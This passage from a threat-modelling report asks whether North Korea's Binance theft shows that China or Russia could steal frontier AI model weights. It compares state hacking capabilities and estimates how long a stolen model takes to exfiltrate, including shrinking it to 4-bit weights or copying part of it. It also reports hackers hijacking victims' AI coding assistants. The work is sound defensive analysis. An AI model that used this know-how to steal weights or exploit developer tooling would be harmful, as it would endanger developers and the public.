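That weakness at fake job interviews matters only if the stronger state has to get in that way. If it can instead use a zero-day that works half the time, its chance of completing the theft rises to nearly 32%. The inference therefore holds only if the stronger state is at least as good in every component that matters for the target, after allowing for other routes. The less complete its advantage is, the more one has to know about the target before drawing any conclusion. Whether China and Russia have this kind of advantage over North Korea is a factual question, and the size of their cyber forces isn't enough to answer it.

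Ranking China's operations above North Korea's on RAND's scale of operational capacity, then concluding that China can do whatever North Korea can, would be circular. RAND notes that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure, and that it simplifies all of these into one scale. It also makes the categories "monotonic", so that each includes the capacities of all the categories below it. A higher-ranked operation can therefore do everything a lower-ranked one can by definition, but the argument has to establish this with evidence.

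The simplification hides differences between attackers, most clearly in OC3, which puts criminal groups and company insiders together. Since each category includes the ones below it, a typical operation by a foreign intelligence agency, at OC4, counts as having everything a disgruntled employee has. But a foreign agency doesn't start with an employee's access, and has to recruit or plant someone, or break in. RAND acknowledges that OC3 is unusually mixed, and says that its score for each method reflects whichever member of the category is best at it. The OC3 scores may therefore describe a combination of abilities that no single attacker has.

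These features of RAND's scale make sense given its purpose. A developer that wants to be safe from everyone in OC3 has to defend against both the employee and the criminal group, so it makes sense to plan for the strongest abilities of each. RAND also tells readers to adjust its levels when the attacker they have in mind doesn't fit. The ratings offer some support for the argument. Eight of the 38 methods are likely to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so the strongest institutions seem to have options that criminals lack. But the scale can't reveal an ability that a weaker attacker has and a stronger one lacks, because its definitions rule that out.

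### Some firm will fall, but which one?

A long list of victims doesn't show that any particular firm, named in advance, is likely to be breached. Suppose that North Korea's hackers target 200 firms, and that each firm independently has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that all 200 escape is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one is breached. On average, four would be breached each year, so newspapers would report several North Korean successes in most years even though each firm's risk was low.

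Even if North Korea can always find some cryptocurrency firm to rob, that doesn't show whether China could steal the weights of one company's latest model, because in that case the target is fixed in advance. The more than thirty smaller thefts that Elliptic attributed to North Korea in 2025 are weak evidence for this reason, and also because the victims had modest defences. One would expect that many successes from an attacker that tries a great many targets.

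North Korea can also switch targets more easily than a thief of AI models could. One exchange's coins are as good as another's, so hackers who find an exchange difficult can try the next. A state that wants a particular developer's best model has to keep working on that developer or settle for something else.

However, the assumption of 200 equally likely victims doesn't fit Binance very well. The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026) describes it as the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, so anyone might well have picked it beforehand as the one most worth robbing. If every exchange faced a 2% risk, the chance that the most obvious target would be hacked was also just 2%. If a list of the ten most attractive exchanges, drawn up at the start of 2025, had included both Binance and Bybit, and each exchange faced a 2% risk over the whole period,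 two or more of the ten would be hacked only about 1.6% of the time. Either something unlikely happened, or North Korea's chances against the exchanges it most wanted to rob were much better than 2%.

The second explanation is more plausible, and it helps the argument, because frontier AI developers are also a short list of obvious targets. But a list drawn up after the thefts deserves some caution. If hackers had robbed two other well-known exchanges instead, it would have been easy to explain why those two were the natural targets.

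How much the distinction matters also depends on whose concern is being addressed. A developer's security team cares about its own weights, but a government may care whether a rival state obtains any frontier model, and the rival may be content with a model from any of several companies. If five developers each face an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights is almost 10%. That is well above the 2% risk to each company but far below the 98% chance of at least one loss among 200 firms facing the same independent risk.

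### What do 57 failures and one success add up to?

A state that singles out one company can at least try repeatedly. Treat the 57 attacks that Binance says it stopped in 2026, and the one that got through, as 58 equal and independent tries. The success rate is then 1 in 58, or 1.7% a try, and the chance that at least one of 58 such tries succeeds is:

1 − (57/58)⁵⁸ ≈ 63%

The calculation illustrates how persistence can make up for a method that fails more than 98% of the time. It is not an estimate of North Korea's chances against Binance, let alone China's against an AI developer.

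One reason is that the 63% hardly depends on how many attacks Binance stopped. For any record with one success in *n* tries, the estimated chance of at least one success in *n* more tries is about the same, at 65% for one success in ten and 63% for one in a thousand. As *n* grows, this chance approaches 1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. If Binance had stopped 570 attacks instead of 57, the calculation would still give 63%.

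The 1.7% success rate depends on Binance's count, which depends on what one calls a try. Changpeng Zhao now says that the hackers may have targeted 1,000 or more employees, according to The National. If each of those approaches was a try, the success rate was at most about 0.1%. He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, says that such deceptions happen every day, according to *AI 成為資安雙面刃 CZ 與何一談幣安駭客事件與產業防線*, from the Chinese-language 聯合新聞網. She describes applicants who sent one person through the interviews and a different person to start the job. If everything from June to October was instead one campaign, North Korea succeeded in its only try.

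The calculation also uses Binance because Binance lost coins. If 20 exchanges each faced 58 attempts in 2026 and only one attempt, on Binance, succeeded, the success rate would be 1 in 1,160, and an exchange facing 58 attempts would have about a 5% chance of losing coins. Nobody has published the counts that would show whether 5% or 63% is closer to the truth, because exchanges that keep their coins have little reason to report how often North Korea tried to steal them. Zhao says that Binance had gone years without a major incident, and including the failed attempts from those years would lower the rate further.

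The 58 attempts also differed in how much effort they took. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) lists compromised browser extensions among the methods. An extension that an attacker offers to everyone takes little effort per victim, whereas the September approach took two staged interviews. A defender can learn little about either method from an average of the two. A developer might stop every low-effort attack and still have a poor chance of stopping a high-effort one.

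The least realistic assumption is that the attacks are independent. The failed June intrusion helped the attackers later, but the defenders could learn too. Many of the attacks that Binance stopped used similar tactics, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). A security team that had learned to recognise one may have found the next easier to catch.

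Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they all meet the same defences. Zhao says that Binance's team had become "a bit complacent" and that its leaders weren't paying enough attention to security. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has let its defences slip in this way, and that each attempt succeeds 3.4% of the time if it has and never if it hasn't. The average success rate is still 1.7% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds falls from 63% to about 43%. Persistence helps an attacker more against defences that fail at random, such as a tired employee's judgment, than against a rule that software enforces every time.

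Employees' judgment does seem to fail at random, even when they have a strong reason to be careful. After the theft, Binance hired an outside company to stage fake attacks on its staff. He Yi says that some employees still failed the test in the following month, although they could lose their jobs if they failed a second time. An attacker who can approach a thousand people needs only a very small chance of fooling each one.

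Zhao makes the common point that defenders must fix every flaw while an attacker needs to find only one. This is true of getting in but less true of the whole theft, because the attackers who got into Binance still needed several more steps to reach the signing service, and an alert defender could have stopped them at any of those steps. If 58 tries give a 63% chance of getting in, but an intruder then gets only one chance at the later steps and completes them 30% of the time, the chance of theft is 19%.

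Persistence also makes "equal effort" the most important condition in the argument. A state twice as likely as North Korea to succeed on each try would have a 3.4% chance per try. Still assuming that tries are independent, if it stopped after ten, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 30%, less than half of North Korea's chance from 58 tries. It would need 29 tries to match that.

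China and Russia could afford that many operations. RAND notes that a state can reuse the tools and infrastructure it has already built, so each further operation costs much less than the first. But even a state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year has to divide them among all the governments, armies and companies that interest it. How many it would direct at one AI developer depends on its priorities, and North Korea's persistence against cryptocurrency exchanges is not evidence of China's or Russia's priorities.

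## Are China and Russia stronger than North Korea at this kind of intrusion?

China appears stronger than North Korea in most of what a campaign against an AI developer would need. Russia probably is too, but less public evidence exists about its staff, budget and supply of zero-days. North Korea may be the best of the three at deceiving engineers, which is how its hackers got into Binance.

| Component | Which state looks strongest | Quality of the public evidence |
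|---|---|---|
| Staff | China | Poor: North Korea's numbers are estimates by its enemy, China's come from a single remark, and Russia has no comparable figure |
| Budget | Probably China | Very poor for all three |
| Zero-days | China | Fair, but limited to cases that somebody detected |
| Intercepted communications | China, then Russia | Good for China, thin for the other two |
| Human agents | China and Russia at recruiting people, North Korea at planting remote workers | Mixed, and mostly from criminal cases |
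| Reach into supply chains | China and Russia, with North Korea not far behind | Good |
| Contractors and criminals | China for contractors, Russia for criminals | Good |
| Deceiving engineers | North Korea | Good for North Korea, thin for the other two |

### Official comparisons and published rankings

*The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, makes the most direct official comparison. The team, which consists of eleven governments including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, describes North Korea's cyber force as a national programme "operating at a sophistication approaching the cyber programs of China and Russia". This puts North Korea behind both, but not by much. Newsday went further in its account of the report and wrote that North Korea now "rivals" them.

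The governments don't explain how they reached this ranking. The only source they cite for it is information from their own members, which outsiders can't check. They also want other countries to enforce the sanctions more strictly, which gives them some reason to stress how dangerous North Korea is.

If they are right, it is a mistake to think of North Korea as a weak state that somehow robs rich companies. But its record is still a minimum estimate of what a slightly stronger state could do. For example, if North Korea would succeed against a certain exchange 30% of the time and China 32%, then 30% is a minimum for China.

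A small gap between China and North Korea does make it harder to extend the minimum to AI developers. If a developer's defences cut any attacker's chances by a third, China's 32% would fall to about 21%, which is less than North Korea managed against the exchange. If China's chance against the exchange had been 60%, it would fall only to 40%, and the minimum would hold for the developer too.

Published rankings of "cyber power" also put China and Russia ahead of North Korea. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, sorted 15 countries into three tiers in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021). It put only the United States in the first tier, China and Russia in the second, and North Korea in the third. Harvard's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy) ranked China second and Russia third of 30 countries, with North Korea outside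 the top ten.

These rankings measure much more than the ability to break into a company. Offensive capability was only one of seven things the think tank judged, along with others such as strategy, domestic security and global influence. The Harvard index scores countries on eight goals and counts what a government intends as well as what it can do. North Korea scores lower for having little say over international technical standards, which doesn't affect its ability to rob a company. The index ranked North Korea first on the one goal that concerns making money.

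Incident counts, unlike the rankings, put North Korea first. AhnLab, a South Korean security firm, counted 86 disclosed operations by North Korean groups in the year to September 2025, against 27 by Chinese groups and 18 by Russian ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lazarus and Kimsuky Behind 86 North Korean APT Attacks* (2025). But a count of disclosed operations depends on who is looking and what they choose to publish, and a South Korean firm naturally sees a lot of North Korean activity. It also gives an attempt to read a professor's email the same weight as the Bybit theft. Neither the rankings nor the counts can show which country is stronger, so the components have to be compared one at a time.

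### Staff and money

South Korean estimates of North Korea's hacking force have risen for more than a decade. A former South Korean defence minister put it at 3,000 people in 2013 (Associated Press, 2015). In January 2015 the defence ministry doubled the figure to 6,000 but gave no further details (Arthur, 2015, *North Korea doubles cyber effort*). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the force had doubled in two years or the ministry had got better at counting it.

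South Korea's official estimate of North Korea's hacking force is now about 8,400 people. South Korea's Cyber Operations Command gave parliament that figure in October 2024, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024), and military intelligence was still using it in July 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Cyberattacks against S. Korean military top 18,000 last year* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *4.4 million attacks from North Korean IPs* attributes the same number to South Korea's spy agency and Joint Chiefs of Staff, as of 2024. These reports probably all repeat a single estimate.

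The estimate may also be out of date. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team believes more North Koreans work on cyber operations than ever before, though it gives no number. In July 2026, Kim Jong-un ordered an expansion of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the spy agency that runs most of the hacking, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Cyberattacks on Korea's military hit five-year high* (2026).

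Most of these people may do support work rather than break into systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Officers Disappearing Every Year... Commissioning Rate Declines Annually* divides an older total of nearly 6,800 into about 1,700 people in attack units and 5,120 in support units. If the same proportion held today, about 2,100 of the 8,400 would be in attack units.

RAND cites a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers for China. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. The figure of 175,000 is 50 times a staff of 3,500, not a count of actual hackers. Wray didn't explain whom he counted as a hacker, and he was speaking to the committee that sets the FBI's budget. Compared with the figure of 8,400 for North Korea, 175,000 would suggest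 that China has about 21 hackers for each North Korean one, but the two figures may well cover different kinds of people. Russia has no comparable official figure in wide use.

The budget figures are less reliable. RAND repeats a defector's estimate, from a 2015 BBC interview, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, or 10% to 20% of its military budget. Even if he was right, the figure is more than ten years old and predates nearly all of the cryptocurrency thefts. The total that Chainalysis gives for those thefts in 2025, about $2 billion, would have covered such a budget at least twice over, before laundering costs, so money may no longer limit North Korea's hackers as much as the country's poverty suggests. China and Russia don't publish what they spend on cyber operations.

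### Does a bigger force mean better hackers?

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military hacking, argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that building a cyber force is much harder than states' announcements suggest. He says a force needs skilled people, exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), other tools, infrastructure to attack from, and an organisation that can make these work together. A government can raise its budget in a year, but it can't produce experienced operators that quickly, and tools are of little use without them.

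A leak from i-Soon, a contractor that hacks for China's police and intelligence services, supports his scepticism. In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred of the company's internal files online, including chats in which employees complained about low pay. American prosecutors charged eight employees in March 2025 and alleged that i-Soon had worked for at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus and billed about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon comes across as a small company scrambling for government contracts, and it would be odd to count each of its employees as the equal of whoever robbed Binance.

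North Korea may also be better than its rivals at keeping its best people. It picks out children who are good at mathematics and computing, trains them intensively and assigns them to hacking. They can't resign to join a technology company. South Korean military cyber officers can leave after seven compulsory years, and The Korea Herald reports that 89 of the 104 commissioned between 2016 and 2019 did so. In China, a large technology industry competes with the state for the same graduates. The state gets some of them back by hiring contractors, but that means relying on companies like i-Soon.

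These are good reasons to ignore the ratio of 21 to 1. They weaken the minimum estimate much less, because it depends on the best people China can assign to an important target, not on the average contractor. Smeets' argument is also mainly about states that set up a cyber command and then struggle to use it. China and Russia have used theirs for many years, and their results are a better guide to their ability than their budgets.

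### Zero-days

Google's security researchers' count of zero-days that attackers have used comes closest to comparing the three states directly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least ten zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups and none to North Korean groups. China has used more zero-days than any other state for nearly a decade.

China did not have this lead in 2024, when Google attributed five zero-days to each country. North Korean hackers can evidently find or buy zero-days, although the published accounts of the Binance and Bybit thefts don't mention any. China's total over the two years is still about three times North Korea's.

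Google published no separate total for Russia. It attributed 15 of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to state espionage groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). At least ten of those were attributed to China, so Russia and the other countries account for at most five. On this measure alone, Russia may have had no more zero-days in 2025 than North Korea had in 2024.

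These counts are small and incomplete. Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 and could attribute only 42, so a few more attributions could change the order below China. The counts also exclude zero-days that nobody noticed. More of those are probably Chinese than North Korean, because Chinese groups concentrate on routers, firewalls and similar devices, most of which can't run the software companies use to detect intruders.

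China also has a system for collecting security flaws, described in *Hand and Glove* (2025) by SWP, a German foreign policy institute. Chinese law requires newly found flaws to be reported. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, runs a national database of flaws and also collects them from hacking competitions. Private companies sort through the flaws and turn the useful ones into working exploits. North Korea has nothing on this scale, though its spy agency began setting up a research centre to develop hacking technology in March 2025.

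Exploits often spread quickly among Chinese hacking groups. Charrier and colleagues have seen several groups use the same new flaw soon after its disclosure, which suggests that they share exploits they would once have kept to themselves. The security company Cisco Talos also saw Chinese hackers exploit newly disclosed flaws almost immediately in 2025. An AI developer that takes a week to install a security update may therefore be vulnerable to China even if China uses no zero-day against it.

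### Contractors, criminals and suppliers

More than 100 companies carry out hacking work for China's Ministry of State Security, according to SWP. They look for flaws, build tools, hijack network equipment in other countries to hide where an attack comes from, and sometimes break into the target themselves. Their quality varies. In April 2020 a researcher at one of them, Sichuan Silence, used a previously unknown flaw against 81,000 firewalls around the world. When victims began to fix the problem, he tried to cover his tracks by deploying ransomware, which locks up a victim's files. The US Treasury later warned that this could have made oil rigs malfunction. He had the skill to find a previously unknown flaw, but his methods were too conspicuous for a state that wanted to steal a model quietly.

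Russia relies more on criminals. It lets them work undisturbed as long as they leave Russian targets alone and occasionally do the state a favour. In 2014 officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, approached Aleksey Belan, a hacker already on the FBI's list of most-wanted cybercriminals. He broke into Yahoo for them and obtained credentials for at least 500 million email accounts, including those of journalists and officials. SWP points out that his criminal record was an advantage to the FSB, because anyone who detected him would suspect an ordinary thief.

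Russia may need help from criminal hackers more than it used to. The war in Ukraine has strained the resources of its hacking units, and criminals are a comparatively cheap substitute. Some also have rare skills. Charrier and colleagues found that a criminal group with prominent members in Russia used a zero-day in July 2025. They counted its use as financially motivated, so it doesn't appear in the state totals. The FSB could in principle ask such a group for help.

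All three states have reached targets through suppliers. Russia's attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, is the most famous example, but North Korea has done something technically similar. In 2023 its hackers tampered with 3CX's desktop phone program, which was used by businesses around the world. They had got into 3CX after an employee installed a trading program they had also tampered with. The security firm Mandiant said it had never seen one supply-chain compromise lead to another.

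North Korea has continued to attack targets through their suppliers. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's crypto theft hits record W2tr* reports that South Korea's spy agency found North Korean hackers had exploited flaws in three South Korean document management products to steal data. One North Korean group, Andariel, got into critical infrastructure networks through an IT maintenance firm, took over more than 20 servers and stole blueprints. Together with the Bybit and DMM Bitcoin thefts, these cases make supply-chain attacks one of North Korea's stronger areas. China and Russia probably still lead, because they have compromised suppliers with far more important customers.

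### What China and Russia have taken from technology firms

Chinese and Russian hackers have repeatedly broken into large technology and telecoms companies. Most of the details below come from the victims and American officials. F5, which sells equipment that manages network traffic, blamed its breach on a state it did not name, and Bloomberg reported that the state was China.

| Victim | Blamed on | How the hackers got access | Time undetected | What they took |
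|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2009–10) | China | A zero-day in the Internet Explorer browser | Unclear; Google noticed in mid-December 2009 | Intellectual property, reportedly including code for its login system |
| SolarWinds and its customers (2020) | Russia | A tampered update that about 18,000 customers installed | About nine months from the first tampered updates | Data from nine US agencies and about 100 companies; some Microsoft source code |
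| Microsoft (2023) | China | A stolen signing key that let them forge logins | At least six weeks | Email from 22 organisations, including about 60,000 messages from the US State Department |
| Microsoft (2023–24) | Russia | A guessed password on an old test account | Late November to 12 January | Email of senior executives and of security and legal staff; later, some source code |
| At least nine US telecoms firms (2024) | China | Mostly flaws in network equipment | Probably one to two years | Call records, some calls and texts, and information about court-ordered wiretaps |
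| F5 (2025) | China, according to Bloomberg | Not published | At least a year, according to Bloomberg | Source code and details of flaws it had not yet fixed |

Source code is the closest thing in these cases to model weights because it is valuable, companies keep it internal, and the owner still has it after somebody copies it. Hackers stole source code from Google, Microsoft and F5. In a separate Chinese campaign in 2025, hackers used malware called BRICKSTORM against several technology companies. Charrier and colleagues believe they were after intellectual property, potentially including source code, which they could search for new zero-days to use in later thefts.

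These cases also show how long Chinese and Russian hackers can stay hidden. Google reported in September 2025 that the BRICKSTORM intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days. The Binance thieves struck only nine days after taking over the wallet engineers' computers. Coin thieves have to finish quickly because the victim can see the money leave, but someone copying terabytes of weights would benefit from months of undetected access.

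The comparison isn't entirely fair to North Korea. Its spies may be just as patient, but the public hears less about them than about its thieves. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Several national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record probably omits the best operations of all three states.

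Some of the intrusions also took less skill than the victims' names suggest. The Russian hackers got into Microsoft in 2023 by trying common passwords until one worked on an account with no second login check. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, called the Chinese intrusion of the same year preventable and blamed it on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

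In the Microsoft breach that RAND cites, Lapsus$, a criminal gang with teenage members, stole source code in 2022. Since a gang like that could do it, Russia's theft of source code from Microsoft is weak evidence of exceptional skill. Russia's breach is still relevant to the minimum estimate, because guessing a password to reach the email of Microsoft's executives is comparable to using a fake interview to reach a signing service.

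Chinese hackers' use of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 is stronger evidence. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and anyone who held it could forge logins for customers' email accounts. Neither Microsoft nor the review board could establish how the hackers obtained it. The hackers took the key itself and used it from outside for weeks, whereas Binance's thieves had to reach a signing service and use it from inside.

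### Intercepted communications

China's intrusions into American telecoms companies, by hackers whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, gave it access to phone networks that North Korea is not known to have. The hackers could see who was calling whom and listen to some calls, and they reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. A state with such access could learn which of a developer's engineers work together, when they travel, and perhaps what login codes they receive by text message.

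Russian law lets the government tap the country's networks, which helps it target employees or contractors who live or travel there. There is little public evidence that Russia has had as much access to American phone companies as China has had.

North Korea is badly placed to intercept communications because few of the world's communications pass through it. Its internet connections are also so limited that attacks from inside the country are comparatively easy to trace. SWP explains that North Korean hackers therefore move to China and Southeast Asia to work. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea relies heavily on Chinese infrastructure, banks and middlemen to launder stolen cryptocurrency and to run its IT workers. It counted 1,000 to 1,500 of those workers in China. Chinese intelligence is therefore well placed to watch some of North Korea's hackers at work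 and copy what succeeds, though there is no public evidence that it does so.

### Deceiving engineers and recruiting them

North Korea's clearest lead is in persuading engineers to run malicious software. Its hackers have used fake recruiters and coding tests for years, and they keep adapting the method. In November 2026 Google described several intrusions into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the group used AI to help deceive people and then abused the victims' own AI coding assistants. Engineers at AI developers also use such assistants, so this skill would apply directly to attacks on them.

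North Korea also plants more workers in foreign companies than any other state is known to. South Korea's spy agency says that some of them now use deepfakes, AI-generated video of another face, to hide their identity in job interviews. But a planted worker isn't necessarily a skilled thief, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises the eleven governments for blurring the distinction. Its example is the theft of $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, in 2024. The thieves were probably IT workers who knew how to exploit the game's software, but they struggled to move the money and showed little skill at hiding it. A planted worker at an AI developer might likewise have access to something valuable but no good way of getting it out, unless he passed the access to one of the hacking units. The eleven governments say that IT workers and hacking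 units sometimes work together.

China and Russia can deceive people too. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name to cultivate a GE Aviation engineer who had come to China to give a talk at a university, and asked him for company files. GE and the FBI found out, Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In 2025 hackers whom Google linked to the Russian state posed as an American official and persuaded Keir Giles, a British expert on Russia, to give them passwords to his email. Giles was unusually well informed about such tricks.

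Two anecdotes, one of them a failure, are poor evidence against North Korea's long record. But they do show that China has an option North Korea mostly lacks. Its intelligence officers can try to recruit an engineer by meeting in person, offering a job or money, or putting pressure on relatives in China. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres while he secretly worked with two Chinese companies. The charges didn't show that Chinese intelligence had recruited him, but it could try to recruit an employee in his position.

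North Korea's lead matters less if there are other ways in. Cisco Talos found that hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had different motives in 2025 but used similar methods, mostly exploiting software flaws or taking over legitimate accounts. Fake job interviews are one way to take over an account. China can also use a zero-day, a newly disclosed flaw, a compromised supplier or a recruited employee. Russia can buy stolen passwords from criminals, as one of its groups does, according to SWP. A developer that stopped every fake recruiter would therefore block North Korea's favourite route but leave most of China's open. The case is less certain for Russia, because its supply of zero-days looks smaller and the war in Ukraine takes up some of its hackers' time.

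## Does North Korea succeed only because it specialises in theft?

North Korea's hackers are practised at deceiving engineers, but they know just as well how cryptocurrency exchanges hold and move coins, and how to turn stolen coins into spendable money. A critic could therefore argue that North Korea has mastered a narrow kind of theft, and that its success is poor evidence of how any state would fare against an AI developer.

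### The case that robbing exchanges is a trade of its own

Some of North Korea's hackers do little except steal cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) reclassifies as three groups what the security firm had tracked as one. LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA spies on foreign companies. PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, which covers the activity the FBI calls TraderTraitor, pursues the largest cryptocurrency thefts, wherever the targets are. GOLDEN CHOLLIMA steals smaller sums more steadily, and CrowdStrike suspects that its task is to provide the government with regular income. Units set up to raise money presumably promote the people who bring it in. Kaja Ciglic, who works on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that North Korea's hacking is best understood as a "state-directed criminal enterprise".

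These thieves have had a lot of practice on very similar victims. The American government first named TraderTraitor in April 2022, four and a half years before the Binance theft, according to the Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. The FBI has linked the group to thefts from DMM Bitcoin, Alphapo, CoinsPaid and Atomic Wallet, all of which handled cryptocurrency.

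Some of what the thieves did at Binance would be useless anywhere else. TRM Labs found that they began preparing at least 36 hours ahead. They paid for the operation with coins from Tornado Cash, a service that makes the origin of coins hard to trace, and collected signatures in advance to use in one burst. According to early findings reported by TechRadar, they also set up an Ethereum program that automatically took any new money arriving in the account.

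Cryptocurrency is also unusually easy to move. A transfer of $1 billion needs no more data than a transfer of $10. Most of the money stolen from Binance was gone in about 20 minutes. Victims can seldom recover much. Binance's partners froze an exceptionally large share of the stolen money, but about 18,270 bitcoin still went to 19 wallets that nobody can freeze.

North Korea has also developed a way to launder what it steals. The FBI saw the Binance thieves converting their coins mainly into ether and expected them to use instant swap services next. CertiK found that North Korea laundered 86% of the haul from one major theft within a month, according to the cryptocurrency site COIN360.

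If North Korea succeeds because it specialises in theft, its record is a minimum estimate only of how well other states could rob cryptocurrency exchanges. China may do worse even at that, because its hackers have had less reason to learn how.

The last point is a real problem for the argument as first set out, because that version passes through an imaginary case in which China robs an exchange. But the same two comparisons also work in the opposite order:

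*s*(China, AI developer) ≥ *s*(North Korea, AI developer) ≈ *s*(North Korea, exchange)

This version assumes that China is at least as good as North Korea at stealing from an AI developer, and that North Korea's hackers would do about as well against an AI developer as they do against an exchange. China doesn't have to be good at stealing coins. Laundering doesn't matter either, because a campaign counts as a success in *s* once the thieves have what they came for, and North Korea had Binance's coins before it laundered any of them.

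The specialisation objection, then, depends mostly on how much of what North Korea's hackers do at an exchange they would also have to do at an AI developer.

### Which stages would a thief of model weights share?

| Stage | Stealing coins from an exchange | Stealing weights from an AI developer | Does practice on exchanges help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right employee | Someone who works on the wallets | Someone who works on the systems that hold the weights | Yes |
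| Running code on a laptop | A fake coding test or a tampered tool | The same | Yes |
| Moving between machines | Stolen credentials and permissions | The same, on a different network | Mostly |
| Reaching the guarded system | A service that signs transfers | Servers that store or run the model | Only if staff can read the weights |
| Removing the asset | A few signed messages | Terabytes of data | Very little |
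| Using it | Laundering | The architecture, enough computers and people to run them | No |

The early stages of these attacks would work almost unchanged against AI developers. TraderTraitor often approaches several employees of one company at once, according to the FBI, and this works on any company whose engineers have public profiles. The malware in Binance's fake coding test replaced a copy of pyenv, a tool that programmers use to switch between versions of Python. It then contacted the attackers' server and erased evidence of its activity, as The Free Press Journal reports. Python is the main language of AI research, so the same trick would work at least as well on an AI engineer's laptop.

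Stealing cryptocurrency and stealing a model take similar skills in moving between machines. In late 2024 GOLDEN CHOLLIMA used a fake recruitment to get malicious Python packages into a European financial technology company. From there the hackers moved into the company's cloud systems, looked up which accounts had which permissions, and diverted its cryptocurrency to their own wallets. Only the last step was specific to cryptocurrency. An intruder who wanted a model would also need to find out which accounts could reach it.

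The resemblance starts to break down at the guarded system. Binance says it found no evidence that any wallet's private key leaked. The thieves didn't need one, because they could get the signing service to sign transfers for them, and a signed transfer is as good as the money. A service that runs a model is different. Someone who takes it over can ask the model questions, but the answers aren't the weights. (A thief could train another model on enough of those answers, but that would produce an imitation.)

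RAND recommends that developers make use of this difference. From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff should work with the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, such as an interface that accepts and returns text. If a developer has done this properly, intruders running a campaign like the one against Binance could use the model but not take it. To take it, they would have to do something closer to stealing Binance's keys. North Korea isn't known to have done that, but Chinese hackers did obtain a Microsoft signing key.

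But RAND also warned in 2024 that many existing ways of working give staff full access to the weights. These include using popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. If an engineer's account can read the whole file, so can an intruder who takes over the account. The comparison with Binance therefore holds up well until the intruder has to move the file out of the developer's network.

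### How long does it take to copy a model?

RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Copying a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit a second, and about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second.

The thief may not need to copy all two terabytes. RAND notes that models still work decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, that shrinks the copy to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of sub-networks that each handle part of the work, and RAND thinks stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might give the thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is 125 gigabytes.

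| Rate at which data can leave | Full copy (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | Quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month from each of 50 accounts | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
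| 400 kilobytes an hour | 571 years | 143 years | 36 years |

Without a limit on outgoing data, the size of the model offers little protection. The Binance thieves moved most of the coins in about 20 minutes. Copying the entire model at 1 gigabit a second would take about 13 times as long, but the whole attack on Binance lasted about four hours, and Binance knew something was wrong for much of that time. On a faster connection, a thief could copy the entire model in about 20 minutes.

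Someone stealing a model also has less reason to hurry, because the original file stays in place and the only sign of the theft may be some extra network traffic. If the intruders could stay unnoticed for 393 days, the average in the Chinese BRICKSTORM intrusions, they could copy the full two terabytes at under half a megabit a second, which is less than an ordinary video call uses.

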